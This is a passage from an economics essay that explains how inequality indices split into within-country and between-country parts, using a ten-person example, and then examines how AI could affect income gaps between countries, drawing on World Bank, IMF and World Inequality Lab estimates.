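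| | Index for A | Index for B | Within part | Between part | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLD | 0.256 | 0.314 | 0.285 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.372 |
| Theil index | 0.262 | 0.345 | 0.320 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.402 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.387 | 0.417 | 0.204 | 0.200 | 0.062 | 0.466 |

The difference between the two countries' means accounts for 23% of inequality by the MLD and 20% by the Theil index. By the Gini it accounts for 43%, and another 13% belongs to neither the within-country nor the between-country part.

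### Which measures split exactly

An inequality measure can be split exactly into parts within and between countries if it is additively decomposable, as every measure in the entropy family is. The split must work for any division of the population, whether by country, age or any other characteristic. Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, defined such measures and noted that they differ only in the weights they put on inequality within groups. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, examined which measures have this property.

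For the generalized entropy family the split is

GE(α) = sum over countries of p_k (μ_k/μ)^α GE_k(α) + GE(α) of the smoothed distribution,

where p_k is country k's share of the population, μ_k is its mean income and GE_k(α) is its own index. With α = 0, the MLD, the weights are population shares, so the within part is 0.5 × 0.256 + 0.5 × 0.314 = 0.285. With α = 1, the Theil index, they are income shares, and the within part is 0.3 × 0.262 + 0.7 × 0.345 = 0.320.

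For every other α, the weights don't add up to 1 unless the countries have the same mean. With α = 2, they are 0.18 and 0.98, so the within part is 0.484, although the index is 0.306 in A and 0.438 in B. A "within" figure higher than inequality in either country is hard to explain, which is one reason researchers mostly use the MLD and the Theil index to split inequality this way.

Shorrocks proved that, among measures that don't depend on the mean and meet fairly weak conditions, only the entropy family splits this way. The argument is roughly that if a country affects the world total only through its size, mean and own inequality, then replacing its distribution with another that has the same three values can't change the total, whatever incomes people have elsewhere. This can hold for every division of the population only if each person's income contributes an amount that doesn't depend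 on anyone else's income, except through the mean. The index is then an average of some function of income, adjusted for the mean. Of these functions, only powers and logarithms satisfy scale invariance.

The Gini generally can't be split exactly into within-country and between-country parts because it weights each income by rank. A Chinese worker's rank in the world depends on how many Indians and Americans earn more, which can't be worked out from data on China alone.

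The weights also have to match the index. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, gives an example with incomes of $0, $46,500 and $43,500, with the first two people in one group and the third in the other. The third person earns 87% more than the average of the first two. If a researcher weights the within part of the Theil index by population and treats the rest as the between part, the between part is −0.056, as if the gap between the groups reduced inequality. With income weights, it is 0.048.

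### Subgroup consistency

For someone who doesn't need the parts to add up, a weaker requirement is subgroup consistency, which means that total inequality rises whenever inequality rises in one country and doesn't fall in any other, while every country's population and mean stay the same. As the textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains, the Atkinson measures are subgroup consistent because they are transformations of the entropy indices, though they aren't additively decomposable. The Gini isn't subgroup consistent.

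The two countries can show both results. Suppose that in A, the person with 6 gives 2 to the person with 8, and the person with 30 gives 1 to the person with 12. A's incomes are then 4, 4, 10, 13 and 29. The mean is still 12, and nothing changes in B. A's Gini rises from 0.387 to 0.393, but the Gini for all ten people falls from 0.466 to 0.464. The two people in each transfer are neighbors in A's ranking, so each unit moved has an equally large effect on A's Gini, and the larger transfer has the larger total effect. Among all ten people, the person with 12 and the person with 30 are four places apart because three people from B rank between them. The smaller transfer therefore counts four times as much per unit and has the larger total effect. The Atkinson index with ε = 1 rises both in A and overall, from 0.311 to 0.320 for the ten people.

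The Gini is awkward for world statistics because it could rise in every country, with no change in any country's mean or population, while the world Gini fell. A reasonable defense is that people compare themselves with foreigners too. If so, the effect of a transfer within country A on inequality should depend on how well off people in country B are, and subgroup consistency is the wrong requirement.

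Relaxing additive decomposability adds few new measures. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that one can compute total inequality from each group's size, mean and inequality, and found that every such measure is an increasing transformation of an additively decomposable one. Cowell reaches the same result from subgroup consistency and scale invariance. So any scale-invariant measure that meets Shorrocks's requirement ranks distributions in the same order as some member of the entropy family.

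The Atkinson index still has a usable split, but its parts multiply rather than add. With ε = 1, the within part for the two countries is 1 − e^(−0.285) = 0.248 and the between part is 1 − e^(−0.087) = 0.083. They add up to 0.331, more than the total of 0.311, but (1 − 0.248) × (1 − 0.083) = 1 − 0.311. It would be worth giving up 24.8% of income to share the rest equally inside each country, and then another 8.3% of what was left to equalize the two countries.

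### The Gini's remainder

The Gini is the sum of the income gaps between all pairs of people, divided by n²μ, which is 2,000 here. The gaps between people in A add up to 116 and those between people in B add up to 292, so the within-country part is 408 / 2,000 = 0.204. The gaps between people in A and people in B add up to 524.

If everyone in B were richer than everyone in A, those cross-border gaps would add up to 25 pairs times the difference in means, or 25 × 16 = 400. Dividing that by 2,000 gives the between part, 0.200. But in five of the 25 pairs, the person from A is richer. The person with 12 has more than the person with 10, and the person with 30 has more than everyone in B except the richest. These five gaps partly cancel the others in the difference between means, but the Gini counts every gap as positive. This adds 124 to the total, so the remainder is 124 / 2,000 = 0.062. The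 remainder is zero when the countries' income ranges don't overlap.

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* credits Lambert and Aronson with another interpretation of the remainder, as an effect of ranking. If the ten people are ranked country by country, with the poorer country first, the person with 30 comes fifth and the person with 10 comes sixth. The rank formula for the Gini then gives 0.404, exactly the sum of the within and between parts. Ranking all ten from poorest to richest raises it to 0.466, and the difference is the remainder.

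Economists have disagreed for half a century about how to treat the remainder. According to Komarova, Mookherjee and Shorrocks concluded in 1982 that the formula needs the remainder but that the remainder is hard to interpret economically. Lambert and Decoster, in *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More*, treat it as information about overlap. They prove that it falls when a richer person gives money to a poorer one in the same group, and that it grows as the poorer group's incomes scale up, until the two means are equal. If all incomes in A grew by the same proportion until its mean matched B's, the between part would fall to zero and the remainder would reach 0.209, half of the total Gini. This is inconvenient for tracking whether poor countries catch up, because much of the fall in the between part reappears in a term that few readers understand.

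*Decomposing Global Inequality* (Modalsli 2017) assigns the remainder to pairs of countries. The method, which extends work by Udo Ebert, puts the income gap between any two people into a cell for their two countries, and the cells add up to the world Gini. For 2005, 188 countries gave 17,766 cells, and the 78 largest made up half of a world Gini of 69.7 on a scale of 100. Gaps between Chinese and American incomes contributed 6%, nearly all of it from the difference between the two countries' means. Of the twenty largest cells, only those for China (seventh) and the United States (twentieth) measured inequality within a country.

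This breakdown shows clearly where the gaps are, but the total of the cross-border cells doesn't measure how much countries differ. If a country split into two halves with identical distributions, half of its Gini would move into the cross-border cell. Modalsli deals with this by separating out the part of each cell that comes from the difference in means.

In the newest proposal, *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, Heikkuri and Schief (2026) split the Gini into within and between parts with no remainder. They set out axioms for how the two parts should behave and show that only one split satisfies them. The within part is the square of the sum of √(p_k q_k G_k) over all countries, where p_k is country k's share of population, q_k its share of income and G_k its Gini. The between part is the rest of the Gini, and it is zero when all countries have the same income distribution.

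| How the Gini of 0.466 splits | Within | Between | Remainder | Between as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.204 | 0.200 | 0.062 | 43% |
| All cross-border gaps, as in Modalsli | 0.204 | 0.262 | none | 56% |
| Heikkuri and Schief | 0.388 | 0.078 | none | 17% |

One can thus use the same ten incomes to claim either that most inequality lies between countries or that less than a fifth does. Heikkuri and Schief's result is much closer to the 23% and 20% that the MLD and the Theil index give. But their between part depends on the shapes of the two countries' distributions as well as their means. The shapes would still differ if A caught up as described above, so the between part would be small (0.008) but not zero.

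### When one country's incomes double

If every income in B doubles, to 20, 28, 32, 40 and 160, while A's incomes stay the same, then by any relative measure only the gap between the countries changes.

| | Within part before | Within part after | Between part before | Between part after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLD | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.087 | 0.271 |
| Theil index | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.082 | 0.227 |
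| Gini coefficient | 0.204 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.324 |

The within part of the Theil index rises from 0.320 to 0.330 because it weights each country's inequality by the country's share of total income. B, the more unequal country, now has 82% of total income, up from 70%. If AI raised all incomes proportionally in a few rich and unequal countries, the within part would rise although no country had become more unequal. If those rich countries were instead more equal than the rest of the world, it would fall.

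Foster and Shneyerov (2000), in *Path independent inequality measures*, turned this into a general requirement. They measure the between part on the smoothed distribution, as usual, and the within part on a standardized distribution, which scales each country's incomes so that all countries have the same representative income, here the mean. A measure is path independent if the two parts add up to the total.

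The name makes sense if we remove inequality in two steps. Equalizing incomes within each country first leaves a Theil index of 0.082, so the gap between countries seems to contribute 0.082. Equalizing the two countries' means first lowers the index from 0.402 to 0.303, so the same gap seems to contribute 0.099. For the MLD, the contribution is 0.087 in either order, because the MLD's weights don't depend on anyone's income. Cowell and Flachaire recall that Shorrocks called the MLD the "most satisfactory of the decomposable measures" for this reason.

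The variance of log income also passes the test if the representative income is the geometric mean instead, but it violates the principle of transfers.

Path independence also protects the MLD's within part from revisions to price data. To compare countries, statisticians convert incomes using estimates of national price levels, which they revise from time to time. Modalsli traces much of the disagreement between estimates of the world Gini to this conversion. A revision that lowers B's price level raises all of B's incomes by the same factor, so it changes the between part of any measure but not the MLD's within part. With the Theil index, the same revision would also change the within part.

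*Within-group inequality* (Fleurbaey, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the Gini. It keeps the usual between part, which depends only on countries' mean incomes and populations, and weights each country's Gini by the square of its population share. In the example, the within part is 0.201 both before and after the doubling. This again leaves a remainder, which is 0.065 before and 0.012 after. The MLD needs no remainder, so the main reason to use this method instead is that readers already trust the Gini, or that the data on very low incomes are too poor for the MLD.

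### Top shares and the Palma ratio

Top shares cannot be split this way, because the world's richest 10% are not the richest 10% of each country put together. With five people per country, it is easier to use the richest fifth, which has 50% of income in A and 57% in B. Across both countries, the richest fifth is the two people with incomes of 80 and 30, who together have 55%.

Suppose B's incomes change from 10, 14, 16, 20 and 80 to 6, 8, 11, 35 and 80. B's mean is still 28 and its top fifth still has 57% of its income, but the two richest people overall now have 80 and 35, which raises their share of total income to 57.5%. Because each country's size, mean and top share are unchanged, no formula that uses only those figures can give the right overall top share in both cases. The Palma ratio has this problem at both ends of the distribution, since the world's poorest 40% are not the poorest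 40% of each country either. In the original example, three of the poorest four people live in A and one in B.

One can also count how many of the people at the top live in each country. Before B's incomes doubled, one of the two people in the top fifth lived in A and the other in B. Afterward both lived in B. The top fifth's share of income rose only from 55% to 59%, so the change in its membership is much more striking than the change in its share. The same count for the world's richest 10% would show whether an AI boom was pushing people in some countries out of that group. The top share also divides exactly by country of residence. The original 55% consisted of 15% of total income going to the person in A and 40% going to the person in B. This division shows which country's residents receive the income, but it doesn't separate inequality within countries from inequality between them.

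Anyone who still wants a within part and a between part can use a Shapley rule, which calculates the effect of each change in every possible order and averages the results. The top fifth's share of income is 35 percentage points above the 20% it would have under perfect equality. Equalizing the countries' means lowers the share by 1.4 points if it comes first but by 8 points if it comes second, an average of 4.7. The rule attributes the other 30.3 points to inequality within countries. Komarova says that researchers increasingly use such rules, which work for any measure, but warns that the results are average effects of hypothetical changes rather than amounts of inequality that exist within and between groups.

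### Three concepts of international inequality

"Inequality between countries" has more than one meaning even before anyone chooses an index. Branko Milanovic distinguishes three concepts of international inequality.

- Countries equal: each country counts once, with its mean income, so Luxembourg matters as much as India.
- Countries weighted by population: everyone in the world counts once, but with the mean income of their country.
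- All persons: everyone counts once, with their own income.

Inequality can rise under one concept and fall under another. Suppose the world has a large poor country of 80 people with a mean income of 10, a small poor country of 10 people with a mean of 5, and a rich country of 10 people with a mean of 50. The MLD within each country is 0.20. Then the large country's mean doubles to 20, the rich country's rises to 75, and the small country's stays at 5. Growth in the large country favors its cities, and the MLD within that country rises to 0.30.

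| MLD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Countries equal | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| Countries weighted by population | 0.208 | 0.189 |
| All persons | 0.408 | 0.469 |

Inequality between countries has risen if each country counts equally, because the small poor country has fallen behind the other two. It has fallen if countries are weighted by population, because most people live in the large country, which is catching up in relative terms. Inequality among all people has risen, because inequality within the large country grew by more than the population-weighted gap between countries narrowed.

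The population-weighted figure is the between-country part of world inequality, because the smoothed distribution gives everyone their country's mean. Adding the within-country part, 0.200 before and 0.280 after, gives the figure for all persons. The figure that counts countries equally is useful for asking whether countries converge, for example when treating each government's AI policy as a separate experiment. But it is not a part of world inequality, and it is a poor guide to how the world's people are doing, because a tiny country can move it as much as China can.

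The two figures that use only national means are also much easier to produce, because they need just national accounts and population counts. The figure for all persons needs a survey of incomes or consumption in every country, or a guess where there isn't one. Modalsli had to use older data or data from neighboring countries to expand coverage from 117 countries to 188.

### Few groups, small shares

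In 2008, Chris Elbers, Peter Lanjouw and colleagues objected to the usual way of calculating between shares of any kind, which is to divide the between part by total inequality. The between part could equal the total only if everyone in each group had the same income. With a few large groups that never happens, so the share looks small even when the groups are far apart. They proposed dividing instead by the largest between part that the same incomes could produce in groups of the same sizes.

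With two countries of five people each, the between-country part is largest when the poorest five people live in one country and the richest five in the other. The country means are then 8 and 32, and the between-country part of the MLD is 0.223. The actual between-country part, 0.087, is 39% of that maximum and 23% of total inequality.

The between part also depends on the number of groups. If we split A into one region with incomes of 4, 6 and 8 and another with 12 and 30, and B into one with 10, 14 and 16 and another with 20 and 80, the between part rises from 23% to 78% of the MLD, although nobody's income has changed. Splitting groups further can raise its share but never lower it, and the share reaches 100% when each of the ten people is a separate group. A higher share for 190 countries than for two blocs of countries therefore does not show that nationality matters more than membership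 of a bloc.

The ordinary share is still valid despite this objection. For the MLD, 23% is how much inequality would fall if the countries' means became equal and nothing else changed, which is often what people want to know. The adjusted figure of 39% has no such meaning, and it changes when the overall distribution does. The adjustment should also matter less for the world's many countries than for a division into two groups, such as countries that build advanced AI and countries that don't. With two groups, the ratio of their means is worth publishing alongside the share. In the example, 23% sounds modest, but mean income in B is 2.3 times that in A.

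## AI and the income gap between countries

Published estimates of the share of world inequality that lies between countries range from about a third to about half. The larger that share is, the more it would matter for the world's people if AI widened the gap between rich and poor countries, compared with AI increasing inequality within countries.

In *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, Milanovic (2024) uses household surveys and converts incomes at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. On a scale of 100, the world Gini rose from about 50 in 1820 to between 67 and 70 in the second half of the twentieth century, then fell from 70 to 60 by 2018. Milanovic splits the mean log deviation (MLD) into inequality between countries and within them, and finds that the narrowing gap between countries drove the fall, even though inequality rose inside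 the United States, China, India and Russia.

Estimates from the World Inequality Lab, which runs the World Inequality Database, are less encouraging. *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of its 2026 report, puts the share of world income at 53% for the richest tenth of adults and 8% for the poorest half. In 1980 the shares were 52% and 6%, so both groups gained share at the expense of the 40% in between. In *Global Income Inequality, 1820–2020*, which uses the same database, Chancel and Piketty (2021) conclude that world inequality has stayed very high since 1910. They report that the gap between countries began to shrink after 1980, but growing inequality within countries offset this.

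| Series | What it counts | Trend in world inequality | Part within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milanovic | Household income per person, from surveys | Gini down from 70 to 60 by 2018 | Rising, but outweighed by the fall between countries |
| World Data Lab, published by Brookings | Consumption per person | Average of the top tenth down from 40 to 18 times that of the bottom half, 2000 to 2025 | About 30% in 2000, over half by the mid-2030s |
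| World Inequality Lab | National income before tax, per adult | The same ratio down from about 43 to 33, 1980 to 2025 | 68% in 2020 |

The 68% figure comes from a summary of the World Inequality Report 2022 in Electronic Payments International, a trade publication. The projection for the mid-2030s comes from the text of a Brookings article, but according to a chart heading in the same article, the within-country part is already above half.

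Estimates of the world Gini show a fall between 2000 and the pandemic. Milanovic puts it at about 9 points, compared with about 5 in Chancel and Piketty's figures for pre-tax income and 7 to 8 in a study that used the World Bank's surveys. The estimates differ more on how much of world inequality is between countries and how much is within them. Bourguignon, comparing several series in a set of slides, describes their "fundamentally different structural components". Most of the difference probably comes from the top of each country's distribution. Tax records and national accounts capture more top income than surveys do, which raises measured inequality within countries, while consumption figures capture less, which lowers it. The split also depends on the index used, which is the Theil index for the World Inequality Lab and the mean log deviation (MLD) for Milanovic.

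### Why China and India move the total

A country's weight in the between-country part depends on its population. For the MLD, if a country's average income grows an extra 1%, the between-country part changes by 1% of the difference between the country's share of world income and its share of world population. A country with 20% of the world's people and 4% of its income lowers the between-country part by 0.0016 for every 1% it grows. This effect shrinks to zero as its income share rises to 20%, and beyond that point its growth raises the between-country part.

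China has gone through most of this sequence. It had between a fifth and a quarter of the world's people and a very low average income when its economy began to grow, so its growth did more than anything else to narrow the gap. Milanovic finds that by about 2018 China had become rich enough that its growth no longer narrowed the gap much, and that its growth may soon add to world inequality. The population-weighted gap between countries stopped falling after 2018 and rose slightly in 2020, when the pandemic shrank India's economy and those of many African countries.

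India is now a large, poor country growing quickly, as China once was. Average consumption in India was a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 and is an eighth today, according to Brookings. That means it has grown about 2.8% a year faster than in the United States. If this continues, the between-country part of global inequality will probably keep falling even if AI sets back dozens of small poor countries, because a country of 10 million people has about 0.1% of the world's population and hardly affects the figure. Only the measure that counts each country once would show that setback clearly.

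Measured inequality also depends on how incomes are converted into a common currency. Purchasing-power parity is the right conversion for living standards, because rent and haircuts cost less in Tanzania than in the United States. But it overstates what a poor country can buy on world markets, including AI subscriptions and chips priced in dollars. At market exchange rates, the world Gini is about 10 points higher. Milanovic finds that median income in the rich core was more than 8 times that in the poor periphery (without China) in 2018 at purchasing-power parity, and more than 22 times at market exchange rates. The market-rate ratio better reflects the gap a government faces when deciding whether it can afford its own data center.

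### Could AI end catch-up growth?

Poor countries have mostly caught up by exporting goods made with cheap labor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that AI could reverse these gains. It reduces the need for labor, which is what poor countries have most of, and for natural resources, which many of them export. It also favors winner-takes-all markets, in which a few firms in rich countries collect most of the profits. On this view, poor countries could become poorer in absolute terms because their export prices would fall relative to their import prices. A rich country's government can tax its winners to compensate its losers, but no comparable system compensates losers in other countries.

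The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* applies the argument to particular industries. Bangladesh relies on garment factories, which are adopting automated cutting and inspection, and the post cites an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 60% of the industry's jobs by 2030. I put little weight on that number because low-wage sewing labor is still hard to replace. The threat to services is more immediate, since language models can already do much of the work of a call center. Countries such as India and the Philippines usually turn to export services as the alternative to manufacturing, so a country that loses both has no obvious industry to turn to next.

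The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) forecasts that AI will widen the income gap between countries. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, before which there was almost no income gap between regions. It describes a capability gap, with about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific offline and fewer than one in five rural residents able to do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet. It also describes a vulnerability gap, because the disruption falls on the people with the least protection against it. The report explains these mechanisms but doesn't estimate how much AI would add to any inequality index.

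Jobs in rich countries are more exposed to AI, which complicates the argument that poorer countries are more vulnerable. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The Center for Global Development accepts that rich countries may lose more jobs, but thinks they can cope better because they have unemployment insurance and retraining.

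Standard trade theory suggests that AI could narrow the wage gap between rich and poor countries. If AI does the work of lawyers and programmers before it does the work of farmers and tailors, it makes skilled labor abundant everywhere. Skilled pay then falls relative to unskilled pay, which narrows the gap because rich countries have more skilled workers. The income gap could still widen, because income also includes profits from AI, and so far the ownership of leading AI companies lies overwhelmingly in rich countries and China. The two countries from the ten-person society have mean incomes of 12 and 28. If all this income is wages, and AI raises wages by 10% in the poor country, to 13.2, and cuts them by 10% in the rich one, to 25.2, the ratio between the two falls from 2.33 to 1.91. If people in the rich country also receive AI profits of 5.6 each, the ratio returns to 2.33, and higher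 profits would push it above 2.33.

### The World Bank's optimism and its simulations

*World Development Report 2026* (World Bank, 2026) makes the strongest case that poor countries could gain from AI. It argues that these countries have too few doctors, teachers, agronomists and managers, and that training them takes decades. An AI system that helps a nurse read a scan, or a farmer decide when to plant, supplies some of the missing expertise at once. Countries can adapt existing models for this instead of building the most advanced ones. AI has also spread quickly. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

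The World Bank estimates that AI could raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. Developing countries also have a smaller share of jobs at risk. These figures describe what AI could do to the tasks in a job, not what people use it for. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that ChatGPT visits per internet user were nearly 50 times higher in high-income than in low-income countries in May 2025. In the poorest countries, a mobile plan with 5 gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of the average person's budget.

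AI doesn't always help the people who need it most. In an experiment in Kenya, an AI business mentor improved results for small firms that were already doing well but worsened them for struggling firms, because their owners more often followed generic advice that didn't suit them.

The World Bank's own simulations suggest that the gap between countries will probably widen relative to where it would have been. They apply estimates of AI's effect on particular tasks to the mix of jobs and current adoption rates in 52 countries. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in the 2020s, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. (In the least optimistic scenario, advanced economies reach 1.3%.)

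| | Growth, advanced economies | Growth, emerging and developing economies | Years to halve the ratio of their outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.2% | 4.1% | about 25 |
| Most optimistic AI scenario | 3.6% | 4.9% | about 56 |

I calculated the last column by assuming that the growth rates continue. Developing countries would keep catching up, but at less than half the speed. These rates are for total output, and the population of developing countries is growing faster. If it grew one percentage point a year faster, then in the optimistic scenario their output per person would grow only about 0.3 points a year faster than that of rich countries, and catch-up would almost stop. The simulations also assume current rates of adoption, and they don't model AI that could do most economically valuable work, the case where Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is strongest.

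The World Bank also projects AI adoption, the share of people who use AI (measured by ChatGPT traffic). In 2025 this share was 24 percentage points higher in high-income countries than elsewhere, and in the baseline scenario the gap grows to 46 points by 2035. On this basis the World Bank sees a "high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries". As with income, whether the gap widens depends on the measure. In the same scenario, adoption rises more than tenfold in poorer countries. It can't rise much more than fourfold in rich countries, where it starts at 24% or higher and can't exceed 100%. So the gap widens in percentage points, but the ratio of adoption in rich countries to adoption in poorer ones falls by more than half.

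AI could be a "lifeline" for poor countries and still widen the income gap. The optimistic scenario meets the weakest standard for "broadly shared", that everyone gains something, but not the standard of proportional gains.

### Who uses AI: the IMF's concentration index

These forecasts are based on what AI could do. The most detailed comparison of how people in different countries actually use it is an International Monetary Fund working paper from July 2026, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026). It uses five samples of about a million conversations each with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from January 2025 to February 2026. The last three samples, from August and November 2025 and February 2026, record the user's country.

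Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task from a US government list of occupations. Fan and Nguyen then group the tasks into nine broad occupations, the finest level at which most countries publish comparable wages and employment. For each task, Claude estimates how long a person would need with and without AI. Changing existing software takes an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and about 18 minutes with it, a saving of about 3.2 hours per conversation. Answering a customer's question saves about 0.3 hours.

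The AI concentration index ranks a country's occupations from worst to best paid and compares their shares of the hours saved with their shares of workers. It is positive if the savings go mostly to well-paid occupations and has a maximum of 1. The formula is

index = 2 × sum of h_s p_s (R_s − ½) / sum of h_s p_s,

where h_s is occupation s's share of all hours saved, p_s is its share of workers and R_s is the position of its average worker in the wage ranking, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three occupations of equal size, with 10%, 20% and 70% of the hours saved, from worst to best paid. Their ranks are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the index is 0.4.

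In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. In the United States, professionals are 23% of workers and account for 84% of the hours saved, but clerical, sales and service workers have a visible share. In Tanzania, professionals are fewer than 5% of workers and account for nearly all the hours saved. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months. Among the 81 countries with complete wage data in all three samples, it fell in 43 of the 61 where it changed. AI use has been spreading from software into education, sales and office work.

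The index is lower in richer countries and in those whose regulations are better prepared for AI, but neither characteristic predicts whether it is falling. Having English as an official language predicts an extra fall of about 0.004 in three months, which Fan and Nguyen attribute to language models learning from laws, textbooks and business documents in English. This effect is small compared with the gap of 0.49 between the United States and Tanzania.

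The formula counts employment twice, because it multiplies an occupation's share of the hours saved, which already reflects how many people work in it, by its share of workers. This makes no difference in the three-occupation example because the occupations are the same size. With the American figures that Fan and Nguyen publish, their formula gives 0.49, while the standard concentration index, calculated, like the Gini, from the area under the curve, would be 0.44. If the hours saved matched employment exactly, their formula would give the United States 0.11 instead of zero. The error is too small to change the contrast with Tanzania.

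A bigger problem affects countries whose index is near 1. If all the recorded hours belong to one occupation, the index is 2R − 1, which depends only on the occupation's wage rank in that country. An occupation made up of the best-paid 2% of workers would give 0.98 whether people had saved ten hours or ten million. In 20 of the 81 countries, all the recorded hours belonged to one occupation, so the index couldn't change with the number of hours saved. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic withholds tasks with few conversations in a country. In the February country data, 29% of conversations have no task, either for this reason or because the software couldn't classify them. Rare tasks are more likely to come from occupations that use AI little, and small samples lose more of them. The index therefore probably overstates concentration in poor countries, and some of its later fall could come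 from more tasks passing the privacy threshold.

Fan and Nguyen list other limits. The data come only from Anthropic, whose users have included unusually many programmers. A broader mix of customers could lower the index without any change in the wider economy. China is missing because Anthropic doesn't operate there. Each sample covers one week and leaves out businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. Including those businesses would probably raise the index, since about half of their traffic is computing work.

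The index's main limitation is that it measures AI use rather than income. If AI helps a Kenyan accountant finish a report three hours sooner, the accountant may earn more, the employer may keep the savings, or the client may pay less. The index also ranks workers only within their own country, so it can't show a gap opening between Kenya and the United States.

Fan and Nguyen value the hours AI saves at each country's own wages and scale up from Claude to all AI services. They estimate savings of $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP across 86 countries, with a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how many conversations they assume. High-income countries account for 96% of the total. The savings are worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones. If all of this became income, the income ratio between the richest and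 poorest groups would rise by about 4%. The growth advantage that the World Bank projects for developing countries without AI would offset that rise in about a year and a half, so present use alone is far from enough to end catch-up growth.

### Where AI profits earned abroad are counted

Valuing the time AI saves at local wages attributes the gain to the user's country. It leaves out the AI seller's profits, which statistics can record in several countries.

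Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces inside its borders, whoever owns the producers. National income adds what residents receive from abroad, such as profits of foreign subsidiaries, and subtracts what foreigners receive from within the country. Suppose firms in a poor country pay 100 a year for an AI service that raises their output by 150. Running the service costs 30 in wages and electricity, and the remaining 70 is profit for a company based in a rich country. The company can record that profit at home, in a low-tax country where its subsidiary holds the rights to the software, or in the poor country, if it runs a data center and a sales office there.

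| Where the company records the profit | Gain in GDP: poor, rich, low-tax country | Gain in national income: poor, rich, low-tax country |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 50, 100, 0 | 50, 100, 0 |
| Low-tax country | 50, 30, 70 | 50, 100, 0 |
| Poor country | 150, 0, 0 | 80, 70, 0 |

The world gains 150 in every case. In the first two, the poor country's GDP rises by only 50 because the 100 it pays for the service counts as an import. Shifting the profit to the low-tax country moves 70 of GDP there, although the work is unchanged. In the third case, the poor country's GDP rises by the full 150, but nearly half of that belongs to foreigners. AI therefore appears to narrow the gap between countries far more in the third case when the gap is measured by GDP than when it is measured by national income.

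Profit shifting can be large enough to distort a whole country's figures. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. Its statistical office now publishes a modified national income that removes such effects. Ordinary national income can also be misleading, because it assigns retained profits to the country where the parent company is resident, even if many of the shareholders live elsewhere, and it changes if the company moves its headquarters.

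World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* puts the net transfer of income from poorer countries to richer ones at around 1% of world GDP a year, about three times as much as development aid, because rich countries earn more on their foreign assets and pay less interest on their debts. AI profits from data centers in poor countries would add to this transfer, but subscriptions to foreign AI services would not, because they count as imports. The transfer could therefore stay at 1% of world GDP even if payments to AI companies multiplied.

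The three series on world inequality would treat the 70 of profit differently. The World Inequality Lab starts from national income, so it would count the profit in the rich country's total and assign most of it to the people at the top. Surveys like those Milanovic uses would miss the profit until the company paid dividends, and would probably miss much of it even then. World Data Lab's consumption figures would include it only when the owners spent it. An AI boom whose profits stayed inside companies could therefore widen the gap between countries in the first series and leave it almost unchanged in the other two.

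## How capital ownership turns AI income into personal inequality

Within a country, too, the effect of AI profits on inequality depends on who owns the companies. If AI shifts income from wages to capital, inequality between people rises only when capital income goes mainly to those who are already rich. This is the case in every rich country, but how concentrated capital income is varies, and that determines how much an inequality measure will change.

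### Splitting the Gini by source of income

Suppose the ten people earn 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 17, 22 and 35 from work, which adds up to 140. The six richest also receive 1, 1, 2, 3, 8 and 45 from capital, which adds up to 60. Their total incomes are the usual 4 to 80, and the capital share is 30%. The Gini coefficient splits exactly by source:

G = (labor share × C_L) + (capital share × C_K).

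C_L and C_K are concentration coefficients, calculated by applying the Gini's rank formula to labor income or capital income alone while still ranking people by their total income. This gives 0.321 for labor and 0.803 for capital, and 0.7 × 0.321 + 0.3 × 0.803 = 0.466, the same Gini as before.

If the coefficients for capital (C_K) and labor (C_L) stay the same, each extra percentage point of capital share raises the Gini by (C_K − C_L) points on a scale of 100. In a country where C_L is 0.35 and C_K is 0.75, a capital share of 30% gives a Gini of 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.47. If the capital share doubles to 60%, the Gini rises to 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.59.

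When the capital share rises and total income stays the same, wages fall by the same percentage for everyone, and capital income rises by the same percentage for everyone. People gain only if capital makes up a larger share of their income than of the country's. In the ten-person society, doubling the capital share cuts the poorest person's income from 4 to 2.3, because all of it comes from work. The person with an income of 30 also loses a little, because capital provides only 27% of it. Only the richest person gains, going from 80 to 110.

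The result changes completely with different owners. The next table keeps the same pattern of wages and changes only who receives the capital income.

| Who receives the capital income | C_K | Gini, capital share 30% | Gini, capital share 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the richest, as above | 0.803 | 0.466 | 0.611 |
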